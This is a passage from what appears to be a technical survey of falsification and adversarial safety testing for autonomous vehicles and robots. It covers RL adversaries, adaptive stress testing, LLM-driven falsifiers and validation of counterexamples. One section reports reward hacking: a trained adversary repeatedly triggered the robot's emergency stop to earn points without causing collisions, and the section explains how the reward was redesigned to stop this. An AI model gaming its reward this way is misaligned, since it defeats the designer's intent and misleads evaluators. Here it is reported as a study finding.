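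State abstraction causes a further problem when the policy uses a camera. "Pedestrian 20 metres ahead" may be a single MDP state, but it corresponds to many images, and the policy may brake for some and coast for others. The algorithm assumes that the policy always picks the same action in the same state, so querying it with one image and deleting the action it didn't choose would produce a false guarantee. It is safer to delete only actions that the policy can never take in that state. The bounds would still be valid, though wider, but establishing which actions are impossible is itself a difficult verification problem.

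A more detailed model quickly becomes too large. Kang and colleagues describe a single test in the driving simulator CARLA with 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Even with ten values for each number, there would be 10<sup>66</sup> starting situations. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, reports that with an earlier Uppaal-based driving tool, the time to compute a safe strategy grew exponentially with the length of the drive, even though the tool's car could turn at only two speeds.

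Researchers answer this objection in different ways. Pranger and colleagues plan to learn discrete models of continuous systems and to develop better abstractions. Gu's newer driving models allow finer steering, and a check before training shows how much sensor error a driving plan can tolerate. Shijubo and colleagues prove that the models learned by ProbBBC converge to the true MDP with probability 1 if the system is a finite MDP of the kind they assume and testing continues forever. Their proof does not establish how many tests are enough for a good model. Tappler and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a model, and note that a complete and faithful one is often unavailable.

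A tester can at least look for signs that the model is wrong by running the policy in a more detailed simulator from some of the states labelled safe. If the model is correct and the required probability is 0.95, 100 independent runs from such a state should produce at most five failures on average. Fifteen or more failures would have a probability below one in a thousand, so they would be strong evidence of an error in the model. Some runs should start in states with low importance, because tests chosen only by the ranking could miss a danger that the model leaves out. The simulator should also use the probabilities assumed for real operation, since the policy would fail more often in unusually bad weather even if the model were correct.

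## Training or prompting a model to propose failing scenarios

A tester can also have a reinforcement learning agent or a language model propose each test, without using a model of the system. This is a weaker use of formal methods than verifying a model, because the only formal part is the monitor that scores each run against the STL formula. If the proposals stop producing violations, there may be none left, or the proposer may be failing to find the rest.

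### Rewarding an adversary

A tester who trains an adversary by reinforcement learning has to define what the adversary observes, what it can do and what earns it a reward. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) for a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. Their adversary observes the simulation's state and controls a simulated worker. At each step it chooses the worker's walking speed, up to 1.5 metres per second, and turning rate, up to 90 degrees per second in either direction.

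The agent earns between 100 and 200 points for a collision, depending on how fast the worker and the robot are moving. If they are not touching but the robot is moving, the agent earns e<sup>−d</sup> points, where d is the distance between them in metres, or about 0.05 points at three metres and 0.37 at one metre. Without these small rewards, the agent would have no reward to learn from until it first caused a collision by chance.

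Huck and colleagues wrote this reward by hand. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) derives it from temporal-logic formulas. Some formulas state the requirement on the system under test, and others limit what the adversary may do. Without these limits, the adversary can make the system fail trivially. For example, in a test of a car that follows another, the car in front could reverse into the one behind.

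A trained adversary is a policy that reacts to what the system does, whereas an ordinary counterexample is a fixed list of inputs. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a pursuer on a grid corners its target by moving up three times and left twice. Those five moves fail if the target starts somewhere else or moves two squares at a time. The researchers report that their trained adversaries still found violations after the system under test changed, which would save engineers from repeating the search after every revision.

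### Adaptive stress testing

An adversary rewarded only for causing failures may find some that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing, first published in 2015, looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe an agent that chooses the disturbances x at each step, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The tester must supply a nominal distribution p(x | s), which gives the probability density of each disturbance in state s. The reward is:

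| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R<sub>E</sub>, a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing |
| Every other step | log p(x \| s) |

The logarithms sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances, so likelier sequences get a higher reward. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure gets a higher reward than any near miss. A more severe crash adds nothing to the reward, so once the agent has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a likelier one.

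Suppose the disturbances are independent, normally distributed sensor errors. An error of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2 compared with no error. If a crash can be caused either by a single error of four standard deviations or by eight consecutive errors of one standard deviation, the single error lowers the reward by 8 and the eight smaller ones lower it by 4 in total. The agent would choose the smaller errors, whose likelihood is about 55 (e<sup>4</sup>) times as high.

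Lee's team developed the method while helping to validate ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system called TCAS. The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

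The prototypes were compiled software whose internal state the search could not read or set. The search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes every random draw in one step, and replaying a list of seeds reproduces a run exactly. The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, built a tree of seed sequences, ran more simulations from the branches that had scored well, and completed each run with random seeds. Similar seeds do not produce similar disturbances, so the search cannot make a small change to a near miss, but it can keep the first part of the run and try a different ending.

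The team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the most likely near collisions to the developers. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters and rewarded the agent when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Engineers can use this second method to check whether a new version fails where the old one did not.

### Rewarding each step

In adaptive stress testing, the reward during a run shows how likely each disturbance was, and the agent learns only at the end whether the disturbances brought the system closer to failing. An algorithm from *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this feedback sooner. At fixed intervals, the agent chooses the next input, observes the output and receives a reward computed from the requirement's formula. The algorithm handles requirements of the form "always A", where the monitor can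 evaluate A from what has happened so far.

Scoring an unfinished run can still mislead the agent. Suppose that on AT1, where speed must stay at or below 120, the car reaches 110, slows to 60 and then speeds up to 100. The robustness of the run so far stays at 10 after the first peak, so an agent rewarded by that number would learn nothing from either later change in speed.

CRLFal, which entered the falsification competition in 2026, avoids this with what Khandait and colleagues call a causation-aware reward, which rewards each step for its own contribution to a violation. In a simplified version for AT1, the monitor would score each moment by its own margin, which is 60 at a speed of 60 and 20 at a speed of 100, so speeding up would bring an immediate reward.

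CRLFal trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the next input based on the system's current output. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from that choice, and its estimates guide the actor's training. In the competition, CRLFal had at most 100 simulations per attempt, which gives at most 1,000 decisions to learn from if each drive has ten five-second segments. It violated AT1 in all ten runs, but AT1 is easier to learn because full throttle is the right choice at every step.

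### What went wrong with the factory robot

Huck and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random walks by the simulated worker, using three starting positions and three laser-scanner settings. Each training run had 20,000 simulated walks. In one collision, the agent had learned to enter through a gap between the areas the robot's laser scanners covered, a design flaw that engineers can fix.

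The first version of the reward added up the points from every step, and the agent often earned points without causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot until the scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped aside so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out. A collision ended the walk, so the agent could no longer earn points for being close to the robot. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, about 270 steps at a distance of one metre earn as many points as the collision with the lowest reward.

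This is reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Ending a walk when the worker had stayed near the robot too long reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers then rewarded the agent only at the end of each walk, based on the walk's riskiest moment. After this change they saw no reward hacking, and training time fell by between 19% and 61%. The agent found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the first reward. Testers should check, before training an adversary, whether it could get more reward by prolonging a run than by making the system fail.

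### Asking a language model

A language model needs no training on the system under test. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, starts without any simulations and prompts the model for one input at a time. Each prompt includes the ten most recent attempts and their robustness. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, each adding information to the one before. The table shows how many runs out of ten found a violation with a small model, GPT-5 nano, and how many simulations the successful runs needed on average.

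| Prompt | What it contains | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP1 | Numbered inputs with their ranges, earlier attempts and scores | 9 runs, 25.2 | 5 runs, 60.2 | 10 runs, 12.0 |
| MP2 | Also signal names and the STL formula | 10 runs, 1.4 | 9 runs, 50.7 | 5 runs, 59.0 |
| MP3 | Also output values over time | 10 runs, 1.4 | 10 runs, 14.2 | 4 runs, 49.5 |
| MP4 | Also the moment that determined the score, and the outputs then | 10 runs, 1.2 | 10 runs, 9.3 | 7 runs, 29.0 |

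To violate AT6b, a car must pick up speed without revving its engine. An output trace shows which of these two conditions the last attempt missed, while a single score does not, which probably explains why MP3 helped so much. More context usually helped, but it could also mislead the model. On CC5, a requirement with several nested time operators about the gaps between cars, the model did best when given only numbers.

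In the main comparison, the researchers used MP4 with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. MP4 ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the tools from the 2025 competition, including two ties with FReaK, which searches a learned linear model. On six requirements, MP4 needed only one simulation in every run. Some of the other wins were narrow, such as 4.7 simulations against FReaK's 6.2 on AT6b.

It found no counterexample on four requirements: AT51 and AT54 (gear changes), NNβ (the magnet with a 4% tolerance) and SC (a steam condenser). FReaK violated all four in every run. The gear requirements are hard for a method guided by robustness scores because gears are whole numbers, so the score stays the same across many different inputs. Random sampling also did badly on these four, with at most three successes in ten, on AT54.

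The failure on the magnet with a 3% tolerance (NN) is more informative. The language model found a violation in only one of ten runs, after 97 simulations, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 38.6. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per run, but at random sampling's average rate, about 93% of random runs would also have succeeded within that limit. Knowing that an input is a "reference position" gives little indication of which sequence of positions will keep the magnet from settling. Testers should therefore run some random tests alongside a language model.

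The number of simulations also leaves out the time the language model takes to answer. On the transmission problems, each attempt with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds. Its 4.7 attempts on AT6b would take over six minutes, and random sampling could finish its 251 simulations sooner if each ran in a fraction of a second. For the satellite model's 84-minute simulations, the language model's response time would hardly matter.

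### Reasoning or remembering

The jump from MP1 to MP2 on AT1 suggests that the input names "throttle" and "brake", the formula, or both can save many simulations. The experiment does not separate their effects because MP2 adds them together. A correct first guess is also weak evidence of physical reasoning. On NNx, another magnet requirement, GPT-5 nano succeeded at the first attempt in all ten runs with MP1, which gave it neither names nor a formula, while random sampling in the same input format never succeeded. Perhaps a simple default guess works there, such as the same value at every control point, which random sampling would almost never produce.

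The model's training data may also have included the answers. The transmission problems have been public for about a decade, and the competition's reports are online. The 2026 report includes hints for each requirement, such as keeping the throttle high and the brake low for AT1. That report appeared too late to be in the training data of the GPT-5 models, which date from August 2025, but earlier material on the same problems may have been. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this among their limitations. Even MP1 might not hide which problem it is, since a brake that ranges from 0 to 325 is unusual.

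Memorization cannot explain all of the model's results. Anyone who has driven a car could guess the answer to AT1, and the model never solved AT51, which is just as public. A better experiment would swap the names of the throttle and the brake, change their ranges, and check whether the model's first guesses got worse. The most convincing test would use an unpublished system.

The same doubt applies to GLLMPro, another 2026 competition entry, which uses GPT-5 and keeps the original signal names. It asks the model for up to eight inputs at once and discards any that are malformed, outside the permitted ranges or identical to an earlier test before they use up the simulation budget. The duplicate check compares numbers to 14 digits, though, so it allows near copies, such as a throttle of 99.99 instead of 100. GLLMPro also asks the model which earlier test each proposal builds on and why, so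 the tester can later see whether the search explored new regions or kept refining old ideas.

### Generating whole traffic scenes

In driving, researchers also use learned models to generate the movements of several road users at once. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes ScenGE, in which a language model reads traffic rules, driving-test questions and descriptions of common crashes, then invents a threat such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. An optimiser then adjusts nearby vehicles to block the tested car's view and escape routes.

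ScenGE's scenarios caused collisions in 82% of runs, averaged over three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. The headline improvement of about 32 percentage points is over the average of five earlier methods, the best of which reached 75%. No temporal-logic monitor checks the scenarios. Thirty licensed drivers rated them highly for plausibility, but a plausible scene may still leave the car no way to avoid a crash. Closed-road tests are better evidence that the threats are real. In these, a test vehicle failed to react in time to a hidden pedestrian in 11 of 15 attempts.

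Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally check the scenario itself in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. A language model turns a description into Signal Temporal Logic (STL) clauses. Each clause names the vehicle it may move and the vehicles it may observe. A type checker then rejects errors, such as a clause that lets the tested car respond before it could have detected the threat, and the language model has up to three attempts to fix them.

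The starting traffic can come from a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. An optimiser then changes this traffic as little as possible to satisfy the clauses. In the braking scenario, the car in front must brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for one second, and the car behind must be on course to hit it if it does not react. The optimiser then keeps the attack fixed and searches for a response that avoids contact and begins no earlier than 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes observable. If it adjusted both cars together, it could satisfy the safety clause by moving the car in front out of the way.

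An STL monitor then accepts or rejects the result. Acceptance confirms that the scenario is the intended one and contains a safe response, but the tester still has to run the real driving software in it. The type checker also cannot detect when a well-formed formula fails to match the description. Zeng and colleagues therefore judged the results with separate code, and found at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that their public data could express. Of the seven related approaches they compare, three have no acceptance test and one relies on a language model's judgement.

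### Repeated crashes and cheap wins

Once an adversary can reliably cause a crash in one way, little pushes it to find another. Adaptive stress testing is designed to search for the single most likely path to failure. Many failures can therefore come from a single defect.

Huck and colleagues measured this by sorting the robot's collisions into nine types, based on direction, speed and whether the scanner had reacted. With the improved reward, reinforcement learning found more types than random walking in four of the nine test settings and fewer in one. It was much better at producing collisions than at varying their type. No method found more than eight types in any setting with a scanner.

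One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for failures unlike those it has already found. The tester has to decide how to measure the difference, and comparing the system's behaviour is safer than comparing inputs, because different pedal movements can lead to the same crash. Another remedy is to group similar failures with a clustering algorithm and report the number of groups instead of the number of failures. Training new agents from other starting positions may also help.

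Once the tester understands a failure, they can also change the requirement formula to "the original requirement holds, or this known failure occurs". Repeats of the known failure then satisfy the new requirement, so the search no longer moves toward them. The description of the known failure should be narrow, or it will hide other defects.

An adversary may also exploit a bug in the simulator, for example by walking through a parked car that the simulator does not treat as solid. Formal limits on the adversary's movements prevent the exploits the tester anticipated. Watching a few of the highest-scoring runs early in training can reveal the rest before the adversary has trained for days to use them.

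Some realistic collisions are unavoidable, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the vehicle's path at the last moment. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. The reward should exclude such collisions, since an agent rewarded for them will keep producing them.

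## Checking that a failure found in simulation is real and relevant

An adversary that exploits a simulator bug or forces an unavoidable crash still produces a run that violates the formula. A rounding error in a results file can make a valid counterexample look invalid. Before engineers change a controller because of a counterexample, they should check it, starting with the checks that take the least effort:

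1. Replay the input on the full simulator, several times if results vary.
2. Compute the verdict again from the recorded signals, using a monitor other than the search tool's own.
3. Confirm that the input stays within the permitted ranges and format.
4. Change the input slightly and see whether the failure persists.
5. Find out whether a competent controller could have avoided the failure.
6. Reproduce it on hardware or a test track, if that is possible and safe.

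A problem at one of the first three steps usually means a mistake in the testing. The other three steps help engineers decide how much the failure matters.

### What the competition's validator caught

Entrants in the 2026 falsification competition ran their tools on their own machines, with different versions of MATLAB and Simulink. They submitted each input with the verdict they expected and, if they had one, a robustness value. Khandait checked whether the verdict was correct, whether the input was within range, and whether the robustness value agreed with the verdict. The organisers introduced this step in 2021 to catch technical and human errors, and Khandait and colleagues stress that they saw no sign of cheating.

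The FalCAuN violations that failed this check include those of CC4, a requirement on the gap between the last two cars in a line of five. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which the gap stays at 8 or more must begin within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN divided these runs into five-second steps. Suppose that, in one of the 30-second windows, the gap is at least 8 only from second 12 to second 18. This six-second stretch meets the requirement, but of the samples at seconds 10, 15 and 20, only the one at second 15 is high enough. The sampled run therefore appears to contain no five-second stretch, and FalCAuN would report a violation. Recording the lowest gap within each step would not help, because the gap drops below 8 in both steps next to second 15.

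The second check catches this error because the competition samples its models every 0.01 seconds. A 100-second run therefore has about 10,000 samples instead of 21, and an ordinary monitor finds the stretch. A tester without a second monitor can at least halve the step and see whether the verdict changes. It would change here, because the samples at 12.5, 15 and 17.5 seconds are all high enough.

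The validator also rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for AFC27, the fuel-control requirement about throttle jumps. AFC27 permits only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, since larger angles belong to a different engine mode. The submitted files contained exactly 61.2. ARIsTEO had used values slightly below the limit, but exporting them to a text file rounded them up because the competition's format limited the number of digits to keep the files small.

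To catch this, the tester should read the exported file back, compare it with the original input, and run the range check and the simulation on the version read from the file. Storing the control points instead of the whole signal would also help. A 51-second throttle signal sampled every 0.01 seconds has about 5,100 values, but the prescribed AFC27 input has only ten constant segments, so ten numbers at full precision describe it exactly.

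Other mismatches remain unexplained. The validator did not confirm the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA, a tool that adds hand-written scores to the search, reported for the magnet. It also confirmed none of the ten violations that Part-X reported for each of AFC27 and AFC29. The organisers plan to investigate these mismatches and check the validator for bugs. When two monitors disagree, the tester should plot the signal around the moment that decides the verdict and work out the result by hand.

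### Repeats and small changes

Identical inputs can give different results because physics calculations, image-processing times and message delays vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites experiments in which up to 74% of the tests in some driving configurations were flaky. Rerunning tests also changed the number of failures found. The paper's method repeats a test 30 times by default, which still gives only a rough estimate of how often a failure occurs. If the failure recurs in 15 of 30 runs, its true rate for that input could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

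Results can also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running the same tests on several simulators and combining the outcomes. A failure that occurs in two independently built simulators is less likely to come from a bug in one of them, though both may share a simplification such as a perfectly flat road. If only one simulator shows the failure, the tester should find out why before discarding it, because that simulator may be more accurate.

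The next step is to vary the input by about as much as real equipment or a human driver would. If 90 of 100 nearby inputs also cause the failure, it should be fairly easy to reproduce. If only two do, the failure may still be real, but it will be hard to reproduce on a track or to confirm as repaired. The size of the violation relative to the simulator's error matters too. The AT1 run that broke the speed limit by 0.2 would prove little about a real car if the simulator's speed could be wrong by 1.

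### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

An optimiser given every other car's future movements can find an evasive manoeuvre that no driver would have found in time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses the more realistic standard of how a careful and competent driver would respond. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a scenario generator designed to produce collisions that such a driver would have avoided.

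At each step, a classifier chooses which nearby vehicle should threaten the tested car. A diffusion model then controls that vehicle. The model was trained on recorded traffic and then refined by reinforcement learning. After a collision, the researchers replay the scene with the attacker's movements unchanged, while a reference driver controls the tested car's speed along its original path. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the researchers attribute the original collision to the tested system.

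The main reference, the Fuzzy Safety Model from Regulation 157, has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, a driver with those limits travels about 11 metres before reacting and at least another 22 before stopping. Even that driver will hit a stationary obstacle that appears 25 metres ahead, but if the obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, a collision is evidence of a defect.

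Xiao's team repeated the analysis with two other reference drivers: a Japanese model of a careful driver, and one that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules about safe distances. They also applied all three to collisions from other generators. The table gives the share of collisions that each reference driver would have avoided.

| Source of collisions | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
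|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, urban traffic | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SafeSim, urban traffic | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, urban traffic | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, urban traffic | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

All three references would have avoided the collision in 73.8% of the 408 urban collisions from CARS, and none would have in 2.2%. Replacing the tested car's planner with each of two others, without retraining the attacker, changed the main figure only to 87.8% and 86.0%. The comparison with SafeSim is weak because SafeSim produced only about 29 collisions, of which 13 (44.8%) were attributable.

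The researchers call their objective attribution-aware, but the reward has no term for attribution and depends only on how the attacker approaches the tested car, whether it hits the car, and how long it takes. They use the reference driver afterwards, as a check. The high rates are presumably due to how the attackers move. They exceeded the limits on acceleration and jerk in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% for SafeSim and 73% for Bezier-CAT.

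The attribution depends on the choice of reference driver. For the same urban collisions, the attributed share ranges from about 80% to 97% depending on the driver model, and different reaction times would also change it. The choice also reflects a view of what people should expect from automation. A computer may react faster than 0.75 seconds, so a crash that a careful human could not avoid might still be unacceptable. Xiao and colleagues report all three results and treat disagreements between them as boundary cases. This is better than reporting a single figure, but an engineer still has to decide which boundary cases to fix.

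These reference drivers also only brake, and steering might have prevented some of the collisions that braking could not. The attributed share is therefore a lower bound on the share of collisions that were avoidable, which probably helps explain the low figures for roundabouts. The replay can also make a collision look unavoidable when the tested car was already driving too fast, because the reference driver starts at that car's recorded speed and can only slow down. Reviewers should therefore keep collisions that the reference driver cannot avoid in a separate file and check the seconds before each conflict began.

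### From simulation to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took failures found in simulation to a test track in California, where they tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, paused in the road, and walked on. A program in Scenic, a language for describing scenarios, set the ranges for when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before pausing, and how long they paused. The formal requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

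About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the safety requirement. The team chose two failing cases, three marginal ones and two safe ones, then tested them on the track in 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
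| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the track, 5 of the 8 runs (62.5%) of cases that failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy, and 14 of the 15 runs of the other cases were safe. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but the 62.5% transfer rate is very uncertain because it comes from repeated runs of just two cases in one scenario.

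The third marginal case shows why testers should try small changes to the input. It had one of the largest margins in simulation, but the team classed it as marginal because similar inputs failed. It was the only case outside the failing group with an unsafe run on the track.

Some of the variation came from the test equipment. The dummy's motor could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person triggered it when a timer ran out. To separate this variation from errors in the simulator, the team measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each run five times with those values. On a measure that combines errors in position and timing, the real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real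 one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly.

Track testing took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to do around 25 runs, so a team can check only a small selection of failures this way.

Few later studies have measured whether failures transfer from simulation to the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality in driving tests. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 of those reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Most compared sensor data or driving behaviour, but similar camera images do not guarantee that a simulated crash will also happen on the road. The review also separates false alarms, which waste engineers' time, from false confidence, where the system passes in simulation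 but would fail in reality. Replaying only the simulated failures cannot reveal false confidence, so track tests should include some cases that passed in simulation, as the 2020 study did.

A newer study, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), uses real tests to check individual simulator measurements. It used simulation to decide where a real vehicle could safely attempt stunts such as a J-turn, a fast reversing spin. The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. On the same curve, a vehicle's turning rate is proportional to its speed, so the real rate should have been about 44% of the simulated one even if the simulator were perfect. The study therefore corrected such measurements for speed before comparing them, but the geometry of the manoeuvre needed no correction. It also found that the simulator's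 errors in lateral acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, since more lateral acceleration causes more roll in a real vehicle. Finding this defect required both the simulated and the real data.

### Reducing a failure to its cause

A failing run may last hours, although only a few seconds of it matter. Delta debugging shortens the run by removing parts of the input and keeping each removal only if the failure still occurs. Valle and colleagues illustrate this with a small rover that leaves its marked circuit at the 17th of 20 recorded points. The algorithm can remove everything after point 17. The failure still occurs when the rover starts at point 9 or point 13, but not when it starts at point 15, so the algorithm moves back to point 14, where the failure occurs again. The engineer now has four points to examine instead of 20.

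If a test's results vary between runs, one run cannot show whether a cut removed the cause of the failure. The basic version of Valle's method groups the original failures by type, picks the most common type, and runs each shortened test 30 times. It keeps a cut if the failure is about as frequent as before and has similar characteristics. A faster version runs each shortened test once, and repeats it 30 times only if the failure does not appear. The researchers tested the method on the rover and on an industrial lift controller, where a test can contain a full day of passenger traffic. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out earlier events that added random variation.

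The method treats a non-significant statistical test as evidence that the old and new failures match. With few failures to compare, that is weak evidence, so an engineer should also watch some of the runs. When a run restarts midway, the rover has the recorded position and heading, but a controller that uses earlier images may behave differently without them.

A short test shows when a failure occurs, and the software's internal records can help explain it. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data through Apollo's own display tool and traced the six unsafe runs to one failure to detect the pedestrian, one wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and four cases of poor planning. They present these causes as hypotheses, which can be confirmed by changing only the suspected cause. For example, if a missed detection caused the crash, giving the planner the pedestrian's true position in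 simulation should prevent it.

Tracing failures to their causes also gives a better count of defects. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests on Apollo's planning software and recorded 520 failures. They grouped these into 156 cases by the software's messages and the vehicles' behaviour, then traced them by hand to 15 causes.

### Confirming a repair

A repair for one of those causes could easily pass the failing test without fixing the underlying problem. Apollo would change lanes only if the distance between the lanes' centre lines was less than half the lanes' combined width plus a buffer of 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit was 3.8 metres. In the failing test, the distance was 3.88 metres, so the car never planned the lane change and gave no warning. Raising the buffer to 0.4 metres would fix that test, but the car would fail again if the centre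 lines were 3.95 metres apart. A better repair might use the map's record of which lanes connect. To check either repair, a tester should try a range of distances and include lanes that the car must not cross between.

Another cause involved a car that had stopped at a stop sign. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the software's stop-sign mode can remove a wall placed for a stop sign. If the car calculated a new route after its front had crossed the stop line, the software switched to ordinary lane following and the wall stayed permanently. If this explanation is correct, failures should also occur at other junctions, and a tester can check for them before and after the repair.

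Kim's team patched four of the 15 causes. The failures disappeared and the researchers saw no side effects, but they do not describe how they tested for side effects. They did not patch the faults that lay purely in the path optimiser, where a change could cause failures in situations that had worked before. A retest should therefore include tests that passed before the repair, and should check requirements that conflict with the one the repair addresses. For example, a car can avoid hitting anyone by never moving, so SafePlanner also counts staying still too long as a failure.

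Testers can also give the engineers only some of the counterexamples for a defect and keep the rest until the repair is finished. If the repaired controller passes the first group but fails the second, the engineers have probably fixed the particular tests they saw rather than the defect. Each failed retest gives the engineers more information about the hidden group, so the testers need new cases after a few rounds.

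The best way to find new cases is to search again on the repaired controller. A surrogate or Mealy machine learned before the repair describes the old controller, so the tester has to update it with new runs or learn it again. An adversary may also need more training, because the repair may have blocked the only attack it had learned.

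## Comparing test generators

A team that searches for failures again after every repair will use its test generator many times, so it matters which generator finds failures with the least work. Published results often don't show this, because generators from different papers have seldom been compared with the same baseline. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 studies, found that 62 compared their generator with an established method, but together they used more than 100 different methods. The survey lists random testing as a baseline in only four studies.

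### Keeping the comparison fair

Every generator should search the same system for violations of the same requirement, with the same permitted inputs and the same number of simulations. Most generators make random choices, so the tester also has to repeat each search with new random seeds.

Benchmarks with the same name can differ. In the competition's version of CC4, the gap between the last two cars must stay at 8 or more for a stretch of five seconds. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* prints the requirement with a stretch of 20 seconds, which makes it easier to violate. The paper also warns that different versions of the F-16 model can behave very differently, especially when the input ranges change.

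The input format matters as much. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report that FReaK averaged 177 simulations on CC4 with the free input format and 1,350 with the prescribed one. It succeeded in all ten runs with each format.

Every comparison should include uniform random sampling because it shows how hard the problem is. The generative-models paper drops any benchmark for which random sampling finds a violation in more than half of 50 repetitions with 75 simulations each. This criterion removed nine of the competition's requirements, including AT2 and all four gear-change requirements. Random sampling can also do fairly well on larger software. When Kim and colleagues replaced both the input generator and the scoring in their tests of Apollo's planner with random inputs, they still found four bugs, 40% as many as with the full tool.

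The tester should also count all the work, including simulations that trained the generator, searches that failed and trial runs used to choose settings. Mosaic, for example, needed 20,000 simulations to build each model before its search began. Tuning is easier to overlook, as with OGAN, which trains one neural network to predict robustness and another to propose inputs. The generative-models paper that introduces OGAN uses the same settings on every benchmark, which is good practice, but it chose the two networks' learning rates from eight candidate values based on performance on those benchmarks. A tester with a new system would have to repeat that tuning or hope that the same settings work.

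### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP comes closest to a common test. Eight tools entered its falsification category in 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The rules specified ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each, and allowed both the free and prescribed input formats. Entrants used their own computers, so the results compare the tools by number of simulations instead of running time.

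The next table shows results for three requirements in the free format. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FalCAuN | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (448) | 8 (472.6) |
| AT2 (engine speed limit) | 10 (7.6) | 10 (17.2) | 10 (179.2) | 10 (128) | 7 (52.4) |
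| CC4 (gap between cars) | 0 | 0 | 2 (618) | 10 (474) | 8 (522.8) |

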